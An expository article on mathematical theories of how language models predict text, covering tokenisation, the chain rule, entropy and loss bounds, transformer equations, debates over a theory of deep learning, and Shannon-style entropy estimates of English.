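# Mathematical theories of how language models predict sequences

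## Language models as probability distributions over token sequences

A language model is a function that takes the beginning of a text and returns a probability for every symbol that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Nearly all of these models use the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. During training, a computer goes through trillions of words of text and adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the symbol that actually came next. A trained model writes by computing the probabilities, drawing a symbol, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Mathematical accounts of why this works so well use probability, information theory and the theory of computation, and they share a few definitions.

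### Tokens and the chain rule

The symbols are tokens, usually words or pieces of words. A tokeniser is the program that cuts text into tokens, and its fixed list of possible tokens is the vocabulary, $V$. Most tokenisers build that list by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the example of the string abcababc, in which the most common pair is ab. Replacing ab with d gives dcddc, and then replacing dc with e gives ede. The string shrinks from eight symbols to three, while the vocabulary grows from three to five.

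Real vocabularies are much larger. The open model OLMo 2 1B has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, and English web pages average 4.79 characters per token (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025, *Large language models and the entropy of English*). A common word like "apple" reaches the network as a single symbol rather than as a series of letters. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) attributes models' trouble with spelling to this.

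Write $x_1,\dots,x_L$ for the tokens of a text. The context of $x_t$ is everything before it, $x_{<t}$, up to a maximum length that the designers fix. The chain rule of probability turns predictions of single tokens into a probability for the whole text:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}p(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 at the start of a text, "cat" 0.001 after "The", and "sat" 0.02 after "The cat". Then "The cat sat" has probability $0.05\times0.001\times0.02$, or one in a million. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that any distribution over token sequences factorises this way. The factorisation is exact, so a model that only predicts the next token can in principle represent any such distribution. Drawing tokens one at a time from these probabilities also gives an exact sample from the distribution over whole texts.

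Texts end, so the vocabulary includes an end-of-text token. If a model had a positive chance of never producing that token, the probabilities of all finite texts would add up to less than one. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) sets out when this happens and shows that it cannot happen in transformers. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives a short proof. The vectors inside a transformer stay within one bounded region however long the text grows, and the last step of the network never outputs exactly zero. The end token therefore always has at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon>0$, so the chance that a text runs past $n$ tokens is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows.

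### What next-token training fits

Let $p$ be the true distribution of text and $\hat p$ the model's. The usual measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D(p\,\|\,\hat p)=\mathbb{E}_{p}\log\frac{p(x)}{\hat p(x)}$, which is zero only when the two agree. Put the chain rule into both numerator and denominator, and the logarithm of a product becomes a sum:

$$D\big(p(x_{1:L})\,\|\,\hat p(x_{1:L})\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim p}\,D\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,\hat p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big).$$

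The left side is the error on whole texts, and the right side adds up the errors on next tokens. Baptista and colleagues show that the training loss differs from the left side only by a constant independent of the weights. Next-token training therefore fits the whole distribution over sequences. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, point out that it is just as accurate to say that this loss trains the model to predict the last $l$ tokens of a passage from the first $k$, for any split.

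The next-token objective rewards more than short-sighted guessing, despite what critics sometimes say, because a model with perfect next-token probabilities in every context also has perfect probabilities for entire novels. But the average on the right runs over contexts drawn from $p$, so a context that hardly ever occurs in human text hardly affects the loss, and training barely constrains the model's behaviour there. A model can reach such contexts when it generates text from its own output.

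Developers usually train the model further after this stage, often by reinforcement learning. The objective is then a reward for complete responses minus a penalty for moving far from the earlier model. The resulting model no longer estimates how text is distributed, so the definitions below apply most directly to the model before this further training.

### Loss, entropy and the floor under the loss

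Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write the loss after a context of $n$ tokens as

$$\mathcal{L}_n=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\hat p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n}).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$, without a subscript, is the average of $\mathcal{L}_n$ over all context lengths up to the maximum. It has a concrete meaning as a code length. Someone who uses the model to compress text needs $-\log_2\hat p$ bits for a token with probability $\hat p$, so the loss is the average number of bits per token. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

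The entropy of a distribution is $-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$, the average code length for someone who knows the true probabilities. The conditional entropy

$$H_n=-\mathbb{E}\,\log p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})$$

is the same thing for the next token when an ideal predictor has the previous $n$ tokens; $H_0$ is the entropy with no context at all. Subtracting one definition from the other gives

$$\mathcal{L}_n=H_n+\mathbb{E}_{x_{1:n}}D\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{1:n})\,\|\,\hat p(\cdot\mid x_{1:n})\big)\;\ge\;H_n.$$

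The inequality holds because a KL divergence is never negative, which follows from $\log u\le u-1$: $-D=\sum p\log(\hat p/p)\le\sum p\,(\hat p/p-1)\le0$. More data, weights or computing power therefore cannot bring a model's cross-entropy below $H_n$. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, stress that the bound holds separately at every position in the context, and that a model meets it only by matching the true probabilities in each context that can occur.

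An ideal predictor can ignore the oldest token, so more context never makes its predictions worse. For a stationary source, whose statistics are the same at every position, $H_n$ therefore never rises as $n$ grows. Since $H_n$ also cannot be negative, it approaches a limit, the entropy rate $H_\infty$. *Relative Entropy and Statistics* (2008) defines this rate equivalently as the entropy of a block of $n$ symbols divided by $n$, for large $n$. Real documents are not stationary, since they have openings and endings, but the assumption is tolerable because training usually cuts its passages from arbitrary places in a long string of concatenated documents.

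Nobody knows $H_n$ exactly for English. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that one cannot tell from the corpus alone whether a high loss on a token is due to a poor model or an unpredictable token. Models do give upper bounds on $H_n$, such as roughly 0.71 bits per byte in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025).

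### A source with two symbols

We can work out all of these quantities by hand for a small enough source. For example, suppose a source emits 0 or 1 with equal probability after a 0, and always emits 0 after a 1, so it never emits two 1s in a row. Riechers and colleagues use a source of this type, called the "Golden Mean process", as one of their test cases.

A 1 can only come from a coin flip after a 0, so in the long run there are half as many 1s as 0s, and two thirds of the symbols are 0. The string 01001 then has probability $\frac23\times\frac12\times1\times\frac12\times\frac12=\frac1{12}$, and any string that contains 11 has probability zero.

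With no context, the uncertainty is $H_0=-\frac23\log_2\frac23-\frac13\log_2\frac13\approx0.918$ bits. With one previous symbol, it is a full bit after a 0 and nothing after a 1, so $H_1=\frac23\times1+\frac13\times0\approx0.667$ bits. Older symbols add nothing. Hence $H_n=0.667$ for every $n\ge1$, and that is also the entropy rate. Here is how four predictors do once they have at least one symbol of context:

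| Predictor | Probability of 1 after a 0 | Probability of 1 after a 1 | Loss (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fifty-fifty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 |
| Right frequencies, no use of context | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.918 |
| Roughly right | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| Ideal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.667 |

The roughly right predictor wastes 0.070 bits per symbol. Most of that, 0.051 bits, comes from the 10% probability it assigns to a second consecutive 1, which never occurs. Its error in the coin's probability adds 0.020 bits. Over a thousand symbols, this adds up to about 70 bits, which is the KL divergence between the two distributions over strings of that length.

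Riechers and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from their version of this source. During training, the loss at each position converged to the theoretical curve, which drops after the first symbol and then stays flat.

### A decoder-only transformer, step by step

Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers, which compute $\hat p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})$. If each word is one token, "The keys to the cabinet" is a five-token context, and a good next token is "are". The nearest noun, "cabinet", would take "is", so to predict "are" the network has to bring information forward from "keys". The equations follow Krishnamurthy, with lighter notation.

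**Embedding.** Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector of $d$ numbers, which training sets ($d=4096$ in Meta's Llama 3). The network looks up the five vectors:

$$h^0_t=W_{\text{emb}}\,[x_t],\qquad t=1,\dots,5,$$

where $W_{\text{emb}}[x_t]$ is the column of the embedding matrix that belongs to token $x_t$. At this point "keys" has the same vector whether the text is about doors or pianos. These vectors start the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every later step adds something.

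**Position.** The attention step below compares vectors without using their positions, so the model must encode position separately. Earlier models added a position vector to each embedding. Many recent ones use rotary embeddings, which rotate the vectors that attention compares. At position $t$, the matrix $R_t$ rotates the $j$th pair of coordinates by the angle $t\,\theta_j$, with $\theta_j=10000^{-2(j-1)/d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the number of coordinates in the vector. Because $R_t^\top R_s=R_{s-t}$, the positions of two vectors affect their comparison only through the distance between them. For example, "cabinet" is three places after "keys", which rotates the first pair by 3 radians and the last pair by almost nothing. The network therefore gets both a fine and a coarse measure of distance.

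**Queries, keys and values.** Each layer first rescales every vector to a standard mean and spread, a step that engineers call layer normalisation (LN). Write $u_t=\mathrm{LN}(h^{\ell-1}_t)$ for the rescaled vector that enters layer $\ell$. Three learned matrices then produce three shorter vectors at each position:

$$q_t=W_Q u_t,\qquad k_t=W_K u_t,\qquad v_t=W_V u_t.$$

The query $q_t$ determines which earlier positions matter to position $t$, the key $k_t$ determines which queries position $t$ matches, and the value $v_t$ is the information position $t$ passes on when its key matches a query. In the example, the query at "cabinet" might match keys that mark a plural subject, and the value at the word "keys" might pass on that the subject is plural.

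**Scores and the causal mask.** The score between positions $t$ and $s$ is a scaled dot product:

$$a_{t,s}=\frac{(R_tq_t)^\top(R_sk_s)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\ \text{ if } s\le t,\qquad a_{t,s}=-\infty\ \text{ if } s>t.$$

The second case is the causal mask, which stops information from flowing from later tokens to earlier ones. The computation at "keys" can use "The" and "keys" but not "cabinet". One pass through the network therefore yields five predictions, one after each token and each based only on the tokens up to that point, so training gets a loss term from every position at once.

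**Softmax attention.** The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$\alpha_{t,s}=\frac{e^{a_{t,s}}}{\sum_{r\le t}e^{a_{t,r}}},\qquad o_t=\sum_{s\le t}\alpha_{t,s}\,v_s.$$

If the scores at "cabinet" are 0, 3, 0, 0 and 1 (made-up numbers), the weights are about 0.04, 0.78, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.11, so the output $o_5$ consists mostly of the value from "keys". A masked score of $-\infty$ gets weight zero. The first token, "The", has only one score, so its weight is 1 regardless of the score. A separate theory covers how much a fixed number of such steps can compute.

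**Heads and the residual stream.** A layer runs $m$ of these computations side by side, each with its own matrices and with $d_h=d/m$. These are the attention heads. The network joins their outputs end to end, multiplies by one more matrix and adds the result to what was there:

$$\tilde h_t=h^{\ell-1}_t+W_O\,(o^{1}_t,\dots,o^{m}_t).$$

Position 5 now holds a vector for "cabinet" plus, in this story, a trace of a plural subject.

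**Feed-forward layer.** Next, a small two-layer network works on each position alone, with the same weights at all five:

$$h^{\ell}_t=\tilde h_t+W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LN}(\tilde h_t)+b_1\big)+b_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each coordinate. Attention moves information between positions; this step transforms what has arrived. At position 5 it could combine "plural subject" with "the noun phrase is complete" and add a component that favours a plural verb. The network repeats attention and feed-forward in every one of its $N$ layers, with new matrices each time. Since each step only adds, the final vector $h^N_t$ is the original embedding plus the sum of all the updates. Baptista and colleagues describe a variant that normalises after each addition instead of before the computation, and there the plain sum no longer holds.

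**Logits.** One last matrix turns the final vector at position 5 into a score for every token in the vocabulary, its logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$z_t=W_{\text{out}}h^N_t+b_{\text{out}},\qquad \hat p(x_{t+1}=w\mid x_{\le t})=\frac{e^{z_{t,w}}}{\sum_{w'\in V}e^{z_{t,w'}}}.$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "are" exceeds that for "is" by 4, "are" is $e^4\approx55$ times as likely. No finite logit gives a probability of exactly zero, so a transformer trained on the two-symbol source can get arbitrarily close to 0.667 bits but never reach it. When generating text, users can divide the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 spreads it out.

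### What the equations leave unexplained

That is nearly all of the computation. Phuong and Hutter (2022) state in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* that essentially complete pseudocode takes about 50 lines. Anyone can compute every intermediate number for "The keys to the cabinet" in a model with public weights, such as OLMo 2, and follow the arithmetic to the logit for "are".

The same 50 lines also describe the network before training, when its weights are random and its predictions are worthless, so they explain less than they seem to. A uniform guess over 100,278 tokens has a loss of 16.6 bits per token. A working model differs from the untrained one only in the values of its weights, which no engineer chose. The head described above that finds plural subjects is an example of what training might produce. The equations don't assign that job to any head, and Krishnamurthy notes that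 designers neither build in nor enforce such specialisation.

With the equations and the weights, one can compute the model's output for any context, one context at a time. This does not explain why the model predicts well on text outside its training set, which is almost all text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{25}$ possible five-token contexts, while a large training set has about $10^{13}$ tokens. Most of those contexts are gibberish, but the number of sensible ones also grows so fast with length that a passage of a few dozen tokens is usually new. The same equations would hold for weights that reproduce the training text and fail on everything else.

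We can explain why a trained network reaches a loss near 0.667 bits on the two-symbol source. The source follows a known rule, under which only the last symbol matters for predicting the next, so the network needs only to map two embeddings to two pairs of logits. For English, nobody can write down the rule, the values of $H_n$, or the facts about a context that an ideal predictor would have to keep. Cagnetta and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the mechanisms and principles behind this kind of learning are still not understood, even though they had every equation and weight of the networks they studied.

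## What a theory of sequence prediction has to explain

A theory would have to answer seven questions to explain the prediction of English as fully as we can explain the prediction of the two-symbol source. For each question, we give a fact to explain and an observation that would show someone had explained it.

1. What makes text predictable? Language models predict English far better than anyone could from word frequencies alone, so text must contain regularities that link tokens to one another, sometimes over long distances. With an explanation, a researcher could measure those regularities in a corpus and calculate, before training any model, how the loss $\mathcal{L}_n$ of a good model falls as the context grows.

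2. What does a model retain about the past? A model may read thousands of tokens, but the last step of its prediction uses a single vector of a few thousand numbers. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, describe the task as compressing the past in order to generate the future. To test an explanation, a researcher would work out which facts about a context an ideal predictor needs, find them in the network's vectors, and alter them with the predicted effect on the output.

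3. What can a model compute in one pass, and what can it compute with generated steps? A transformer has a fixed number of layers. It solves some problems at once and others only after a chain of thought, meaning intermediate tokens that it generates and then reads. An explanation would tell us in advance, for a new task, whether a given network can do it in one pass and how many generated tokens it needs otherwise.

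4. How does a model adapt to a context without changing its weights? After a few examples of an invented code in the prompt, a model can often continue the code correctly. This is in-context learning. An explanation would predict how quickly the loss falls with each added example, and what the model does when the examples contradict its training.

5. Which of many possible rules does training find? UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that infinitely many functions can match the training data and differ elsewhere. Training often finds one that works on new text, and sometimes one that fails there. Someone who understood this could look at the architecture, data and training method and name the learned rule, along with the inputs on which it will fail.

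6. Why does loss fall as a power law? As developers add data, weights or computing power, the reducible part of the loss shrinks roughly as a fixed power of the amount. The test is to predict that power, the scaling exponent, without fitting it to loss curves. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call this a decisive test and report that no framework passes it reliably in realistic settings. A theory could hit one exponent by luck, so it should get several right on different datasets.

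7. How does further training turn a predictor into an assistant or an agent? A network that only continues text becomes one that answers questions and carries out long tasks. An explanation would let developers measure the predictor and forecast which abilities a given course of training will produce, and how the model will behave outside the situations it trained on.

The questions overlap. For instance, no training method can find a rule that the network cannot compute, so the answer to question 3 limits the answers to question 5. But a rule that a network can compute may still be hard to learn. Transformers learned two tasks easily one at a time but only slowly together, according to *Theory of Neural Language Models*, the report by Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues on a July 2025 seminar at the German computer science centre Dagstuhl.

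### Formal work on further training

Little mathematical work addresses question 7. UK AISI asks how to extend theories of training to reinforcement learning, and says it knows of no earlier work on this. The extension is difficult because the model generates its own training data during reinforcement learning, so the data change as the model does. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) also call the theory of how the two stages interact limited, though their paper is one of the most developed attempts.

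They start from a simple procedure called Best-of-$N$: draw $N$ responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. If the model gives correct responses a total probability of 0.001, a thousand draws contain at least one correct response about 63% of the time. With a probability of one in a billion, a thousand draws are almost useless. The model must therefore give good responses a probability that is not too far below $1/N$. Chen and colleagues measure this with the coverage profile,

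$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the distribution of whole responses in the training data and $\hat\pi$ is the model's. The profile is the share of responses, drawn from the data, that the model makes at least $N$ times too unlikely, so lower is better. The paper proves that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-$N$ to succeed, provided that the data themselves contain good responses often enough.

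A low loss guarantees good coverage only weakly. For $N$ above $e$, the general bound is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)\le\frac{D(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)}{\log N-1}.$$

Suppose a model's excess loss is 0.01 nats per token. Over a response of 1,000 tokens, the divergence is 10 nats, and the bound drops to one half only when $N$ passes a billion. Real models do much better. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to response length, but coverage did not depend on length. They prove that next-token training can improve coverage faster than loss if some model in the class matches the data exactly. Coverage could also get worse during training while the divergence kept improving, so the model with the lowest loss is not always the best starting point for later training. The proofs cover Best-of-$N$, and the link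 to reinforcement learning is less well understood.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only makes rare successes common. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, cites evidence on both sides. Given enough attempts, models without reinforcement learning often solve the same problems as models with it. But in one controlled experiment, models that had learned functions $f$ and $g$ separately then learned $f(g(x))$ through reinforcement learning. Qu argues that the outcome depends on whether the starting model can carry out each step on its own and whether it ever produces a complete solution. In Qu's tests, models that performed every step reliably could still fail to improve if they never produced a complete solution. A modest amount of training on combined steps made large gains possible. Qu's explanation fits both sets of findings, but the tests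 used three small models and synthetic tasks.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) isolates the benefit of adding reinforcement learning in an experiment on parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. On strings of 50 bits, transformers did better when reinforcement learning followed next-token training than with next-token training alone. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that the behaviour of any agent competent at goals with several steps contains enough information to reconstruct an approximate predictive model of its environment. The reconstruction becomes more accurate as the agent handles longer goals and makes fewer mistakes, but the guarantee is trivial for goals of a single step. The theorem does not address how further training produces a capable agent.

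All of these results concern tasks with a checkable answer or a definite goal. Very little comparable mathematics explains how training gives an assistant its manner or its readiness to refuse a request.

### What form a theory should take

Researchers who want a theory disagree about what it should look like. Simon and colleagues want a "learning mechanics", modelled on physics. It would follow coarse quantities such as the loss through training and predict their average behaviour, much as the physics of gases predicts pressure without tracking each molecule. They set seven requirements:

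- Fundamental: it starts from the architecture, data, objective and update rule, and eventually derives any other assumption from these.
- Mathematical: it makes unambiguous quantitative statements.
- Predictive: simple, repeatable measurements can check its claims.
- Comprehensive: one picture covers the training process, the internal representations and the final weights, without trying to describe every detail.
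- Intuitive: it favours simple insight over technical complexity.
- Useful: it reduces trial and error in choosing training settings, helps with the design of datasets and supports safety work.
- Humble: it states where it stops working.

A power law fitted to loss curves meets the second and third requirements but not the first, so question 6 remains open even though the curves are regular.

UK AISI warns that safety arguments about a model's average behaviour give little assurance if an attacker can force the model into rare, unsafe states. A theory that predicts only the training loss has the same weakness, because the loss is also an average.

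A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar placed more emphasis on proofs of impossibility, which can save engineers from trying to build what cannot work. Such a proof covers every possible setting of the weights, which no experiment can do, but it applies only to the idealised transformer that its assumptions describe. The group also wanted theory to identify the design choices that make a capability easiest to learn.

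Barcelo and colleagues write that a unified theory of what transformers can and cannot do is not yet in sight. Most existing work covers what networks can express, and comparatively little covers what they will learn in training. In most sciences, a theory yields hypotheses, experiments test them, and the results change the theory. The seminar's working group agreed that this loop is not yet well established for language models, because researchers run large experiments mostly to raise benchmark scores.

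Golowich and colleagues object that most formal frameworks apply only to certain architectures or tasks, and often predict little about the models that people use. They call for "simple universal abstractions" that are realistic enough to test on deployed models and simple enough to support proofs. They therefore treat a model purely as a map from sequences to probabilities, and propose low logit rank as a candidate universal property. Because this approach leaves out the architecture, its results can apply across architectures, but it cannot explain how a transformer computes those probabilities.

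Interpretability researchers start from a trained network and look for the features and circuits that produce its behaviour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) holds that researchers should explain how a network generalises, and that a good explanation exposes the structure the network has learned. The Dagstuhl participants wanted interpretations that people can read, that are faithful to the network's computation, and that let users change that computation. These aims can conflict. For example, there are exact methods for converting a transformer into a finite automaton, but the resulting automata are far too large to read.

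Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology. They consider interpretability still mostly qualitative, and expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself. This division of labour is plausible, because the seven questions need different kinds of answer. Question 3 is about what is possible, so it needs proofs. Question 6 is about an average, and question 2 requires looking inside a network.

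### Whether such a theory is possible or needed

Many researchers doubt that any of this will succeed. The simplest reason is that people have worked on theories of neural networks for decades and still have no general one. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, attribute the difficulty to the scale of language models and the number of phenomena, such as in-context learning, that do not appear in smaller ones. Simon and colleagues reply that many of the regularities worth explaining became visible only recently, that far more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. These points justify patience more than they show that a theory is close. Simon and colleagues also expect partial theories to be useful long before anyone can derive the behaviour of a whole language model.

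A deeper objection is that there may be no simple theory to find. Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* connects machine learning to computational irreducibility, the idea that the outcome of some processes can be found only by running every step. The publisher's description of the essay concludes that the field may never have a simple unifying theory. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes the stronger claim in its title, but accepts that partial explanations have scientific and safety value. It cites a "Complexity Gap Theorem", by which any explanation much simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. The idea behind such results is that an explanation reproducing every output would itself be a program for the model, so it could not be shorter than the shortest such program.

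This rules out a short explanation that is right about every input, but none of the seven questions requires one. For example, a theory could correctly predict a scaling exponent, which is a single number, without predicting anything about any particular sentence. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic response to Simon and colleagues, observes that different architectures often learn similar functions from the same data, which suggests that their complexity is not irreducible. This evidence is not conclusive, because the similarity could have a common cause that is itself too complicated to state.

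*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that learning remains opaque even to someone with full access to the mechanism, perhaps because of intrinsic properties of the training method. Simon and colleagues also attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than lack of access, but they see full access as a reason for optimism because researchers can measure every weight and rerun any experiment within their budget.

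Other critics accept that a theory may exist but doubt that it would help. *Quick paper review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that were already known, and that it will not reveal the algorithms a particular network has learned. Its main practical success is a set of rules for tuning a small model and transferring the settings to a large one, but the reviewer notes that engineers can also find these rules by experiment or with simple toy models. A commenter instead concluded from the weak results that the missing theory is a theory of data. The reviewer replied that data cannot be the whole explanation, since a rock does not generalise however much data it gets. Simon and colleagues likewise want both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from it.

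The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that AI working alone is unlikely to solve the problem suddenly, and that people will need to understand AI systems in order to oversee them. Their forecast about AI working alone looks less secure than it did in April 2026. A month later, an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that had stood for eighty years (Park, 2026, *Automation Without Understanding*). The point about oversight still holds, because it does not depend on who finds the theory. Park gives the example of a small network that had learned modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network used discrete Fourier transforms, which turn addition into rotation around a circle, and the researchers could decode it only because they already knew that mathematics.

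## Statistical regularities of text over short and long distances

Some of the regularities that help predict text are local, such as the "u" that follows nearly every "q", and others link words that are pages apart. Researchers study both by measuring how fast the conditional entropy $H_n$ falls as the context grows, and this work is much older than language models.

### Shannon's guessing experiment

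In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon (1951) worked with 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. If all 27 were equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits. Taking letter frequencies into account lowers this to 4.03 bits, knowing the previous letter lowers it to 3.32, and knowing the previous two lowers it to about 3.1. Shannon had no frequency tables for longer combinations, so he relied on people's implicit knowledge of the statistics of their language.

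A subject guessed the next letter of an unfamiliar passage, and kept guessing until the answer was right. In one typical run of 102 symbols, the subject got 79 on the first guess and 8 on the second, and only 8 took more than five guesses. The list of guess counts contains the same information as the text, because an identical twin of the subject could use the counts to reconstruct it. The entropy of the counts therefore limits the entropy of the text. If $q_i$ is the share of letters that an ideal guesser gets on guess $i$, then

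$$\sum_i i\,(q_i-q_{i+1})\log_2 i\;\le\;H_n\;\le\;-\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i.$$

The right side is the entropy of the counts if we ignore any pattern among them. The left side is the lowest entropy that fits the same counts, which occurs when all the letters possible in a given context are equally likely.

For the main experiment, Shannon took a hundred 15-letter samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and added a test with 100 letters of context. With 100 letters, the first guess was right 80% of the time, and the lower and upper bounds on entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. These bounds are the source of Shannon's figure of roughly one bit per letter. The estimates are noisy, however. The upper bound is 1.8 bits with seven letters of context and 2.3 bits with eleven, although more context cannot make text less predictable. The lower bound also assumes an ideal guesser, though Shannon's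 rough calculations suggested that this assumption did not invalidate the bound.

### Following the curve with language models

A language model can play the same game, and its loss at each context length gives an upper bound on $H_n$. To compare models with different vocabularies, researchers convert the loss to bits per character. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a loss of 2.56 nats per token, or about one bit per character. *Know Your Limits* (2025) cites transformer-based compression of Wikipedia to 0.85 bits per byte, compared with 2.58 for the common program gzip. A byte of English text is nearly always one character. A model's loss gives no lower bound, because a better model might achieve a lower loss.

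Scheibner and colleagues used language models to extend Shannon's curve about a hundred times further. They ran four models: OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B, and one with 1.7 billion weights that they trained themselves. They used nine collections of text, including C4 (a cleaned web sample of more than 365 million documents), two versions of Wikipedia, BBC news, stories with their summaries and analyses, and two collections of poetry. For C4 they averaged over 30,000 passages of 4,096 tokens, or nearly 20,000 characters, each. Their own model could take only half that length.

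On C4, the loss was within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters and kept falling slowly out to contexts of about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly. The loss on Wikipedia also kept falling. Poems were harder to predict, and the loss on them seemed to level off, though this could be due to the models' training data rather than poetry itself.

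As contexts grew longer, a larger share of tokens became almost certain, and the rest became somewhat easier to predict. Each effect contributed about half of the improvement. When Scheibner and colleagues trained their own model, its loss at short contexts soon came close to its final value, while its loss at long contexts improved much more slowly.

A falling loss does not quite prove that $H_n$ falls, because the loss is only an upper bound. Suppose a source has a short memory but a model has not fully learned its rules. The model could then use a long context to work out the rules, and its loss would fall even though an ideal predictor would gain nothing. It therefore matters that Scheibner and colleagues also looked for distant correlations without any model. They counted pairs of characters at a distance $d$ and computed the mutual information,

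$$I(d)=\sum_{a,b}P_d(a,b)\log_2\frac{P_d(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)},$$

which is the number of bits that one character reveals about another. It is zero if the two are independent. With about a billion pairs, they found a steep drop over the first 5 to 10 characters, and then a weak tail that extended for thousands. The tail on C4 roughly followed $d^{-0.12}$ over at least a hundredfold range of distances. On Wikipedia it was weaker and seemed to drop more sharply after about 1,000 characters.

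The C4 tail shrinks by a factor of only 1.7 when the distance grows a hundredfold, which is close to no decay. Stable differences between documents would produce a similarly flat tail. For instance, if some pages are full of digits, a digit in one place makes a digit 5,000 characters away more likely. The tail therefore confirms that distant characters are correlated, but it is weaker evidence that they depend on each other directly.

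Scheibner and colleagues conclude from the falling loss that direct dependencies extend across nearly 10,000 characters. If these dependencies stopped at some range $R$, $H_n$ would be constant for all $n>R$. The loss could also fall because the whole text shares a hidden variable, such as its topic, which a predictor identifies more precisely as it reads. But this would explain the C4 curve only if the text had less than half a bit of entropy per character once the topic was known. That is about the uncertainty of choosing each word from eight equally likely options, and a topic in the ordinary sense leaves many more words open.

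### Hilberg's hypothesis and Zipf's law

Shannon thought the entropy was levelling off at around 100 letters. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's results on logarithmic axes and saw a dozen points close to a straight line. He conjectured that the entropy of a block of $n$ characters grows like $\sqrt n$, even for very large $n$, as Dębowski (2011) recounts in *Excess entropy in natural language*. If so, $H_n$ would fall like $1/\sqrt n$ and the entropy rate would be zero, so text would become perfectly predictable given enough context. Dębowski considers this unrealistic but does not rule it out.

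A weaker version, the relaxed Hilberg hypothesis, allows for a positive entropy rate. In its simplest form, the entropy of a block is

$$H(x_{1:n})\approx H_\infty n+A\,n^{\beta},\qquad 0<\beta<1,$$

so $H_n$ approaches its limit like $n^{\beta-1}$. The information that two neighbouring blocks of length $n$ share is then

$$2H(x_{1:n})-H(x_{1:2n})\approx(2-2^{\beta})\,A\,n^{\beta}.$$

The $H_\infty$ term cancels, so the shared information grows without limit whether or not the entropy rate is zero. In a hidden Markov model with $k$ states, however, the two blocks can share at most $\log k$, because the first block provides information about the second only through the state at the boundary.

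Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, estimated the shared information with Llama 3.1 405B on Wikipedia and on books from before 1919, and found that it grew as a power law across thousands of tokens. They also proved that a model's memory of the past must grow at least as fast as the shared information to keep capturing all of it. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a model can store the past and still use it badly. A transformer stores keys and values for every token, so its memory grows in proportion to the context. State-space models such as Mamba compress the past into a state of fixed size. In a test on the old books, a transformer with 125 million weights and a Mamba model with 130 million performed about equally well early in a passage, but the transformer did better later.

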